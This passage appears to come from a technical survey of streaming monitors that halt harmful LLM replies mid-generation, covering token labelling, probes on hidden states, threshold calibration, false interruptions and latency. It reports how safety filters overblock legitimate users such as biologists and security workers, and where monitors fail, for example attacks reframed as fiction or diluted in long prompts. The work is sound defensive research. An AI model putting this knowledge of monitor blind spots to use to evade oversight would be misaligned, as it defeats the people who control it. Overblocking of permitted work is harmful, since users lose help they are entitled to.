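Marking where a reply turns harmful in the training data avoids giving its opening a contradictory label. Li, Sheng and colleagues built such a dataset, FineHarm, with about 29,000 replies, to train their Streaming Content Monitor. The monitor is a separate model that reads the text, but training it raises the same labelling problem.

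The researchers first tried to label harmful words by comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored version, and by asking a strong language model to pick them out. Neither method gave sensible labels. They eventually had a language model judge each sentence, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. This is a crude approximation, since "car" gets the same label as "steal" in a sentence about stealing a car. Even so, the labels separate harmful passages from harmless ones, and only about a third of the words in harmful replies count as harmful.

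The training combines a loss on these token labels, a loss on the whole reply and a term that links the two. The last comes from a simple rule: if a reply is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be. With c_reply as the predicted probability that the whole reply is harmful and c_max as the highest token score, the term is

−log(1 − c_reply + c_reply · c_max)

If c_reply is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising that token score to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09. The opposite mistake, where c_reply is 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, adds a penalty of only 0.01. The term should therefore reduce misses more than false alarms. In the 7-billion-parameter version, adding it raised recall on harmful replies from 92% to 97% and lowered precision from 99% to 97%.

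That version wrongly stopped 2% of harmless replies, compared with 37% for the model trained on complete replies. The monitor stopped half of the harmful replies within the first tenth of their tokens, and the average stop came 18% of the way through. But the test replies came from the same dataset as the training replies and were labeled in the same way.

Other groups have tried to locate the start of harm more directly. For half of the harmful replies in their corrective training set, Lenin and colleagues generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began. Errors within 16 tokens of that point count three times as much in this phase of training, which penalizes the guard more for getting the timing wrong.

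*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) used an existing guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, as a teacher to find the first harmful token. Its monitor, ToRA, passes the writing model's hidden states through slightly modified copies of that model's upper layers, which takes more computation than a plain probe. ToRA learned from 128 sampled positions in each reply. The teacher found where the harm started in 88% of the harmful replies. In the rest, the sampled positions were labeled "safe" and only the last token was labeled "harmful". ToRA can therefore inherit the teacher's mistakes about where harm starts.

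Zibakhsh and colleagues compared three monitors on 813 harmful replies, after setting each threshold to flag at most 5% of a separate set of safe replies. ToRA caught 84% of the harmful replies, the teacher caught 85%, and SingProbe, which reads the hidden states as they are, caught 72%. With a limit of 1%, these figures fell to 60%, 61% and 49%, so the choice of threshold made a bigger difference than the choice of monitor.

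### Learning the timing without token labels

Kelp, the monitor from Li, Wu and colleagues, reads the writing model's hidden states and needs only whole-reply labels. It keeps a memory, s_t, that it updates at every token:

s_t = (1 − z) · s_(t−1) + z · ŝ_t

where ŝ_t summarises the new evidence. If z were always 0.3, this would work like the moving average in the table. Kelp instead computes z from the current hidden state and the existing memory, so strong evidence can change the memory quickly and weak evidence hardly changes it. A small extra step extends the latest change a little further in the same direction, and a classifier converts the memory into a score.

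The timing comes from assumptions built into the loss. Training pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards harmless and those of the last ten towards the reply's label. In between, it penalises changes from one token to the next, especially drops in the harm score. Ideally, the score stays low throughout the first phishing reply, while in the second it rises once and stays high. The labels don't mark where that rise should be, so its position depends on the hidden states.

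The assumption about the first ten tokens is false for replies that are harmful from the start, as nearly all the harmful replies in HaloGuard's first training set were. The loss trains Kelp not to flag such replies during their first ten tokens, but it also discourages Kelp from flagging a reply merely because the request looked dangerous.

Adding these terms to the version with a memory raised F1 under the any-token rule from 0.51 to 0.83 on replies to requests from WildGuard, a safety dataset. On S-Eval, another safety dataset, F1 rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. The improvement also depends on the memory. Adding the terms to a simple classifier without one lowered F1 on WildGuard from 0.50 to 0.41.

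In a test that replaced flagged replies with a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 7.74 to 7.66, so the monitor only slightly reduced the quality of ordinary answers in this test.

Kelp later appeared under a new name in *PlugGuard* (2026), which reports a 22.80% gain in F1 over other streaming guardrails. The earlier paper reported a 15.61% gain, but its comparison included guards that read finished replies. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by another group, measured a lower average F1 for Kelp (73.2) than for the Streaming Content Monitor (74.5) or the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream (77.0) on three collections of replies.

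Fang and colleagues argue that token-level training is unnecessary because a guard model that can classify a complete reply must already have accumulated the evidence while processing it. Their method looks for that evidence in the guard's hidden states, though the same idea could apply to the hidden states of the model writing the reply.

They convert each hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder. For every feature, they take its highest value in each of many safe and unsafe examples, and then calculate

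s_j = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (spread in unsafe + spread in safe)

where spread is the standard deviation. A feature whose peak averages 5 in unsafe examples and 1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, gets s_j = 2. If both standard deviations were 4, it would get only 0.5. The method keeps the highest-ranked features, typically 32. At each new token, it multiplies their current values by s_j, adds them up and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold. It still needs labels for whole examples, but it doesn't have to spread those labels over the tokens or train a new classifier.

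NExT-Guard's average F1 on the three collections was 84.3. Nearly all of its lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best streaming competitor scored 63.7. The two were almost level on Aegis 2.0, at 82.9 and 82.7, and NExT-Guard was behind on BeaverTails, at 81.2 against 84.6.

Fang and colleagues also asked people to mark the first harmful token in 300 replies. NExT-Guard tended to stop near that point, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often stopped earlier. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on individual keywords. If they are right, the average stop at 18% of a reply is partly the result of stopping too early. But because all the marked replies contained harm, this test cannot distinguish a guard that reacts to keywords from one that correctly predicts harm before it appears. The test would also need harmless replies with similar openings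 to tell the two apart.

### Predicting harm that is not yet on the page

A score of 0.5 on the phishing opening describes the text so far poorly, but it could be a good forecast of how harmful the continuation will be. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (*Predict, Don't React*, 2026) train a text-reading guard, StreamGuard, to make such forecasts. For each opening, they have four language models write four continuations each, have another model score all 16 for harmfulness, and use the average score as the training target. If four of the 16 phishing continuations were clearly harmful and the others clearly harmless, the target would be 0.25.

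Copying a whole reply's label to each of its tokens also produces a forecast, but that forecast depends on the mix of replies in the training set. A guard trained this way can learn to treat "I" or "The" as dangerous because many harmful replies begin with those words. Sampling continuations gives such openings a low target if most of them are harmless. The target still depends on which models write the continuations, since a model that often refuses makes an opening look safer than another model would.

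StreamGuard, which uses forecasting, caught more harm than Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 harmful replies that Zibakhsh and colleagues used. It flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the first harmful passage and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their false positive rates on harmless replies that sound dangerous were about the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

*AERIC* applies the idea to the hidden states of the model writing the reply. Its main component learns to recognise that harm is about to begin. If harm starts at token o, the training label at token t is

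label_t = 1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

With H = 10 and harm starting at token 50, tokens 40 to 50 have the label 1. Later tokens have the label 0 again, because the harm has already started. The starting points come from FineHarm, so this forecast still relies on detailed annotations.

By itself, the component raises too many alarms on replies that are emotionally intense but appropriate, such as careful advice to someone in distress. AERIC therefore adds a component that recognises safe or calming replies and another that compares the current hidden state with the one for the prompt. The researchers trained the latter on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, to pick out the changes typical of the unsafe ones. The combined score is

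g_t = hazard_t − α · support_t + β · drift_t

where α and β are positive constants. AERIC smooths g_t with the same moving average as in the table, with a weight of 0.3 on the latest value. On the harmful advice test, the hazard component alone had an AUROC of 0.69. Subtracting the evidence of support raised it to 0.84, and adding the drift raised it to 0.86. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what acceptable replies to difficult questions look like.

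It is less clear how much AERIC predicts from the reply itself. In the HarmBench test with Qwen3-8B, it raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens on 64% of requests, and within the first eight on 58%. That early in a reply, the hidden states may mostly reflect the request. The test also counts every alarm as a success, whether the reply would have been harmful or a refusal. A monitor that only recognised dangerous requests could therefore do well on it. Lenin and colleagues found that their first guard used this same shortcut.

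### Escalating before stopping

All these methods reduce the number of false alarms, but some will remain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design meant to make most of them harmless to the user. A probe that needs little compute checks every exchange, and a high score sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of ending the reply.

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads that model's hidden states throughout the reply. The second-stage check is a separate model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads the request and the reply together, because some replies look innocent without the request. It then combines the two results, using the raw scores before their conversion to probabilities:

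z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the system flags an exchange when z_final is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the reply continues. If the classifier instead gives 1 while the probe still gives 2, the final score is 1.55 and the system flags the exchange. A probe score of 6 would outweigh a classifier score of −4, with a final score of 1.5. In TrajGuard, by contrast, the judge alone makes the final decision.

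The probe's score is worth keeping because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of stored attempts to get past the safeguards agreed less than those of two text-reading classifiers of different sizes. Combining the probe with the larger of these classifiers left fewer misses than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation. Equal weights worked nearly as well as the best weights in those tests, so the exact choice of 0.55 and 0.45 probably matters little.

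From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without interrupting anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Stopping a reply at every escalation would therefore interrupt users about 110 times as often as stopping only at flags.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, although Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the 50 queries may have been dangerous, so the figure is an upper limit on false interruptions during that month. It also applies to a narrow set of topics that few users ask about. A monitor for all kinds of harmful content, or for factual errors, would have far more borderline cases.

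A second stage cannot correct the probe's misses, because it receives only the exchanges that the probe flags. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly everything dangerous, and the extra escalations use more computing time. In more than 1,700 hours of organised attempts to defeat the full system, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions.

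The paper compares the 0.05% with two figures for earlier systems, 0.38% and 0.073%, which measure different things. The 0.38%, from the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, is the percentage-point increase in refusals when Anthropic's researchers applied their improved classifiers to a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. The 0.073% is the refusal rate of a later version of the same design, which has separate classifiers for requests and replies. Cunningham and colleagues built this version as a baseline and measured its refusal rate on production traffic in the first week after deployment.

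Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the new rate with the earlier 0.38%. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. Two intermediate systems without a probe had even lower refusal rates: 0.038% for a single classifier that read the request and reply together, and 0.036% for a two-stage version. On these figures, the system with the probe needed less compute and was harder to defeat, but it did not refuse less often than those two systems.

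## False interruptions

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% counts whole exchanges. A monitor that can stop a reply at any token has hundreds of chances to be wrong in each one. Suppose that it raises a false alarm at a given token of an acceptable reply with probability p, and that its errors at different tokens are independent. The chance that it stops an acceptable reply of T tokens is then

1 − (1 − p)^T

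If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each token, it will stop 39% of acceptable 500-token replies and 86% of acceptable 2,000-token replies. To stop no more than 1% of acceptable 500-token replies, it must wrongly flag no more than about one token in 50,000.

### Errors per token and errors per reply

In practice, errors come in clusters, so the formula usually gives too high a figure. Neighbouring tokens' hidden states are computed from nearly the same text, and a moving average carries most of one token's score over to the next. Errors also cluster by topic. An acceptable reply about blasting in quarries may score high for a whole paragraph, while a soup recipe never comes near the threshold.

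The share of acceptable replies that a monitor interrupts depends on how its errors are distributed as well as on its error rate per token. Suppose one token above the threshold is enough to stop a reply. In 1,000 acceptable replies of 500 tokens each, 500 of the 500,000 tokens wrongly score above it, an error rate of 0.1% per token. If the errors are scattered at random, they stop about 394 replies. If they come in ten runs of 50 tokens, each in a different reply, they stop ten. The share interrupted can range from 0.1%, if all 500 errors fall in one reply, to 50%, if each falls in a different reply.

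The simplest way around this problem is to set the threshold using whole replies instead of individual tokens. A monitor stops a reply if the highest score in it crosses the threshold, so engineers need to know how high that score gets in acceptable replies. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if any step in it sets off the monitor.

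They choose the threshold by conformal risk control. Engineers collect n acceptable replies that the monitor has not seen in training, and record the highest score in each, after any smoothing. They then take the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of these replies that would set off an alarm and ε is the share of acceptable replies that the operator is willing to interrupt. The added 1 allows for the next reply, whose score nobody knows yet. With 999 replies and a limit of 1%, k can be at most nine, so the threshold goes at the tenth-highest of the 999 recorded scores. A limit of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 acceptable replies, and with exactly that number none of them may set off an alarm.

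The method keeps the false interruption rate within the limit on average across the sets of replies the engineers might have collected, but an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of sets. If that share is 5%, the stricter version would allow three alarms among the 999 replies instead of nine.

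In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, both versions of the procedure kept false alarms within their limits. But limiting false alarms doesn't make a weak score better at catching bad replies. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. The writing model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, caught about half. None of their tests used hidden states, though the procedure works with any score.

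The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration replies and future replies are random draws from the same source. A new group of users, an updated model, a shift to longer prompts or an attacker can break this assumption. Such a mismatch may explain why TrajGuard, without its judge, raised far more false alarms than its threshold was meant to allow. The test requests probably looked more suspicious than the validation data.

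### Tests designed for repeated checking

Sequential tests accumulate evidence as the reply grows, so the monitor can check at every token without adding to the total risk of a false alarm. Their central tool is the e-process, which *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses to detect watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify machine-written text.

An e-process measures evidence against the hypothesis that the reply is acceptable. It starts at 1, and each token multiplies it by some factor. If the reply is acceptable, each factor must average at most 1, given everything that came before. The chance that the product ever reaches 1/α for an acceptable reply is then at most α, however long the reply is. An operator who tolerates false alarms on 1% of acceptable replies can therefore stop a reply when the product reaches 100.

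Suppose a token scores "high" 10% of the time in acceptable replies and 50% of the time in bad ones. A high score multiplies the product by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a low score multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. In an acceptable reply, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1, as required. Three high scores in a row take the product to 125 and raise the alarm. If a low score comes between them, the product reaches 69 and the monitor needs a fourth high score.

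The problem is again that high scores cluster. If a high score in an acceptable reply is followed by another 60% of the time, the average factor after a high score is 3.2 and the guarantee no longer holds. The watermark paper avoids this problem by building each factor from a single token in a way that makes the factors independent. A monitor that reads hidden states doesn't have this independence.

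*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how far the actual false alarm rate can exceed the nominal one. Its monitor adds up the amount by which a signal exceeds a baseline. In the first run the baseline was 0.15, but the signal averaged 0.23 even in healthy output, so the total almost always rose and the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of responses. After the researchers raised the baseline to 0.41, the false alarm rate fell to about 20%, still four times the nominal 5%. They explain that their calibration describes tokens in general, whereas the theory requires it to hold at each token given the previous ones.

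*E-valuator* (2025) estimates how likely a sequence of scores is in successful and unsuccessful runs, and adds a correction for errors in these estimates. In the comparison by Schirmer and colleagues, a version without the correction exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions from a Mistral model, while the corrected version stayed within them. The corrected version caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter single threshold, but caught them later. On this evidence, an operator gains little from the more complicated test, at least when there are enough acceptable replies to calibrate a threshold.

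Resetting the evidence creates a further problem. TrajGuard resets its moving average whenever the judge clears a reply, and each reset gives the distance score another chance to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) handles resets by dividing up the permitted error. The j-th segment of the reply gets

δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²)

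and these shares never add up to more than δ, however many segments there are. If δ is 5%, the first three segments get 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. The method decides when an answer contains enough information to stop, so its guarantee doesn't concern harm or truth, but a safety monitor could divide its allowance in the same way.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a reply claim by claim and goes back to rewrite any claim that a guard model flags. It proves an upper limit on the risk in the final text, as scored by the guard model. This guarantee doesn't cover false interruptions, so it still holds when the guard wrongly flags medical advice and the patient doesn't get it. Part of the theory also assumes that one unacceptable claim makes the whole reply unacceptable. A reply that states a myth and then refutes it could violate this assumption, and a streaming guardrail may stop such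 a reply too early.

### When bad replies are rare

Even a low false interruption rate can mean that most halts are mistakes. Take 100,000 replies, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones. If it wrongly stops 1% of acceptable replies, it makes 90 justified halts and 999 unjustified ones, so only 8% of its halts are justified. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it makes about 50 unjustified halts and the justified share rises to 64%. The general formula is

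justified share = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of replies that are bad, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. With r at 90%, the justified share is:

| Bad replies | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 15% |

The table includes a 10% column because researchers often report results at that false positive rate, as *AERIC* does. That rate is fine for comparing monitors, but in ordinary use it would stop far too many harmless replies. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, replaces AUROC with a version that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at low rates determines whether a classifier is fit for production.

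Lowering f also lowers recall. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal calibration to classifiers that read emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of 10,000 emails were bad, false alarms would fall from 392 to 78, missed bad emails would double from about 12 to 25, and the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 32% to 69%. Whether fewer false alarms are worth the extra misses depends on how much harm a missed email can do.

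If a single missed answer could help someone build a weapon, an operator may reasonably accept a monitor that is wrong nine out of ten times it halts a reply. That error rate is much harder to defend for a monitor that looks for wrong dates.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how false alarms increase with prompt length. Their probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts that were mostly source code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long harmful prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or among the code.

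Probes that average over the whole prompt nearly always missed these attacks, because the prompts contained so much code that the harmful request barely changed the average. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 others score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did only a little better.

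Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. The maximum can rise but never fall as a prompt gets longer, and among 900,000 harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by accident. One such design adds up the highest scores from 20 "heads", each of which learns its own way to score tokens. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

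| Probe | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

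The design that the researchers selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest window:

v̄_t = Σ α_j·v_j / Σ α_j, summed over the last ten tokens

score = the largest v̄_t in the prompt

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its weight. The window is short enough that 900,000 tokens of code can't dilute the score of a request, and one stray token has less influence than it would in a plain maximum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had proposed taking the maximum of a plain moving average for the same problem. That method also caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged more than ten times as many harmless long prompts.

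Training on long prompts worked about as well as the window design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds without using any long prompts, so the results for the 20-head design illustrate what can happen when a threshold is applied to inputs unlike those used to set it.

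The selected probe's errors clearly do not accumulate independently. If they did, a false positive rate of 0.7% on the short prompts would imply a rate of about 47% at 900,000 tokens, even if those prompts had been 10,000 tokens long. The measured rate was 1.23%. The added code may be easier to recognise as harmless than the requests themselves, which would also help keep the rate down. However, the 20-head design shows that one cannot count on clustering to keep false alarms rare.

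Kramár and colleagues don't report how often the cyberattack probes now deployed in Gemini raise false alarms, and they leave flagging replies mid-generation to future work.

### Which harmless users get stopped

False interruptions mostly affect people whose work resembles what the monitor looks for. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.71% of harmless short prompts about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. It also flagged 11.48% of longer conversations about security that never turned malicious. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the text instead of using a probe on hidden states, it flagged 14.09% of the short cybersecurity prompts and 19.67% of the longer conversations.

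False alarms on harmless security questions are partly a design choice. To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They considered occasional mistakes on such questions acceptable. A limit on the overall false-alarm rate doesn't protect the people who ask them. If 2% of acceptable replies concern security and a monitor stops half of those, its overall rate rises by only one percentage point.

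The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it used filters to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the rate per request was probably a good deal lower, since a session can contain many requests. The rate was far higher for biologists because, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

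The launch post calls the filters "separate AI systems", and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers that run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time. Both suggest that the filters read text, but neither rules out a probe like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* bases its explanation of the filters on Anthropic's research papers. Fable 5 is therefore good evidence about which users a cautious filter stops, but weaker evidence about internal monitors.

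Many of the interruptions were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the filters block even though the company knows they are likely to be harmless. With a wider margin, a disguised attack has to look more like an innocent request to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It then added a classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

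Anthropic later listed what the security filters should and shouldn't block. The work it considers harmless includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents and analysing malware. Blocks on this work are likely to be false positives. The filters also stop a large fraction of low-risk work that could serve either attack or defence, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

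The biology filter affected people including students, healthcare professionals, and patients asking about symptoms or laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

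Exam questions provide an independent check on false interruptions because requests to answer them are almost always harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, apparently because blocked questions counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the filters diverted to it, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks.

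A user can also set off a filter without writing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A filter may therefore block a harmless question because the user uploaded a server log with traces of an attack.

Making filters visible may increase false positives. Anthropic initially hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards from users and later apologised for doing so, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. The company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives. It still decided that users should be able to see when a safeguard has acted.

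Fiction writers face a similar problem because attackers also present their requests as stories. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite requests for cyberattacks as narratives, and the selected probe missed 42% of them. If the threshold were low enough to catch most of the missed requests, the probe would probably also flag thrillers with a plausible hacker. Anthropic's posts on Fable 5's filters cover science, medicine and security, but include no figures for fiction.

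Published false positive rates can leave out some legitimate requests that are blocked. In describing Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The August biology update still deliberately blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus would not count as a false positive, even if the answer would have been acceptable.

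## Latency: computing time, detection delay and text already shown

A monitor that waits for more evidence makes fewer false interruptions, but the model keeps writing in the meantime. Whether the alarm still comes in time (the fourth premise of the argument for halting) depends on three quantities, which papers often merge under the name "latency":

- Computing time is how long the monitor takes to turn hidden states into a score.
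- Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of a defect and the alarm.
- Holding time is how long the operator keeps finished text from the user so that a check can come first.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds (ms). Its monitor takes 0.5 ms to score each token and raises the alarm at the tenth token of a dangerous passage. If the software displays every token immediately, the user sees nearly all of those ten tokens. To hide them, the operator has to delay all text by ten tokens, or about 200 ms. Doubling the monitor's speed would cut this delay by 0.25 ms, while raising the alarm five tokens sooner would cut it by 100 ms.

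### When a token's hidden state becomes available

In the answer about *The Origin of Species*, the model computes the hidden state that leads to "Charles" before the software chooses the word. It computes the state that reflects "Charles" one step later, in the pass that also produces the probabilities for "Darwin".

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe could flag a hallucination before the model commits to the text, using the hidden state from before the next token is chosen. They did not test stopping a reply partway. Their model always took the most probable token, so the hidden state fully determined the choice. When a model draws tokens at random, the state determines only their probabilities. Suppose the correct answer, "Charles", has a probability of 0.95 and "Alfred"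 has 0.02. Either token would be drawn from the same hidden state, so a probe has to give both the same score. The score can reflect the mistake only after the model has read "Alfred".

To check a token before showing it, an operator must therefore hold back at least that token. If the alarm comes d tokens after the defect begins, the operator needs a buffer of d + 1 tokens to hide the whole defect. In the earlier ten-token example, harm began at token 6 and the moving average triggered the alarm at token 8, so the buffer would have to hold three tokens.

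The choice of layer changes the time at which a probe's score is ready by a fraction of a step. A probe on a middle layer gets its input about halfway through the forward pass, so its score can be ready before the model has finished computing the next token's probabilities. A probe that reads every layer can't produce its score until the last layer has been computed.

### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for a probe that reads all layers of Gemma 3 27B, taking the model to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. The weighted sum takes two operations per number, a multiplication and an addition:

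2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate monitoring model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The model generating the text needs about 54 billion by the same rule, and the probe adds less than 0.001% to that.

The second-stage check uses far more computation than the probe. If the computation used by Anthropic's previous streaming design is set at 100, a two-stage system without a probe used 27.8. About 77% of that went to the first-stage classifier, which read every exchange, and the rest to a larger classifier that read about 10% of them. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which adds almost no computation, would leave about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of exchanges instead of 10% would reduce this to 3.5, the figure the paper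 reports for the finished system. Nearly all the remaining computation is therefore in the second stage, and a more efficient probe would save almost nothing.

### What the published times include

Operation counts don't translate directly into time, because a chip also spends time moving data and starting each operation. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) reports a measured checking time of less than a millisecond per token. Other published figures look similar but measure different things.

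| Source | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | under 1 ms per token | a probe on the writing model's hidden states |
| *PlugGuard* | under 0.5 ms per token | an internal monitor with 20 million parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | 5.2 ms per token | TrajGuard with its judge, as an average |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues | 1.3 to 6.7 ms per answer | one pass over the stored states of a finished answer |
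| Lenin and colleagues | 0.37 ms per token per stream | a separate text guard checking 64 replies at once |

Shu and colleagues' probe reads a single middle layer and runs in under a millisecond. They describe it as a low-compute substitute for a strong guard model, optimised for speed rather than accuracy. It reproduces most of the guard's decisions.

TrajGuard's 5.2 ms is an average that few users would experience. On ordinary instructions, the system called its judge only about six times per 100 requests, so most replies had no pause. Liu and colleagues also tested the judge without the monitor, and running it every 40 tokens in replies of up to 128 tokens added 750 ms per reply. If the replies ran to the limit, that is three calls of about 250 ms each. A user whose reply sets off an alarm therefore waits perhaps a quarter of a second.

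The same paper gives 190 ms per reply for the full system and 0.8 ms per reply for the monitor alone. The first number matches 5.2 ms per token only if the replies averaged about 37 tokens. The second may be too low because, without the judge, every alarm ended the reply, and the many false alarms would have shortened the average response time by cutting off good answers.

Salehmohamed and colleagues compare 1.3 to 6.7 ms of probing with 4.33 seconds of generation, and conclude that the overhead is negligible. That is clearly true for a single check at the end of an answer. But each probe reads the hidden states of the whole answer, in a table with room for 96 tokens. Running a probe after each of 96 tokens would take 0.12 to 0.64 seconds, or 3% to 15% of the generation time. That is still acceptable, but no longer negligible for the slowest probe. They also report no generation time without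 hidden-state extraction, so we can't tell from their test how much time extraction adds.

The 0.37 ms per token that Lenin and colleagues report for HaloGuard 2.0 measures throughput, not delay. The guard takes 23.7 ms to score one token from each of 64 replies, which averages 0.37 ms per token, but each token still waits the full 23.7 ms for its score. With a single reply, the step takes nearly as long, 22.2 ms, because starting the operations takes more time than carrying them out. The guard scores one token while the model writes the next, so it slows the stream only if its step takes longer than the model's. If the model wrote 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 ms, the guard would fall another 2 to 4 ms behind with each token.

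### Why serving software gets in the way

All the internal monitors in the table need access to the model's hidden states. In commercial service these are often unavailable, because the software that runs a model for many users rearranges the computation to save time. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) reports that vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models this way, gave no access to important internal states, and presents a plug-in that adds it.

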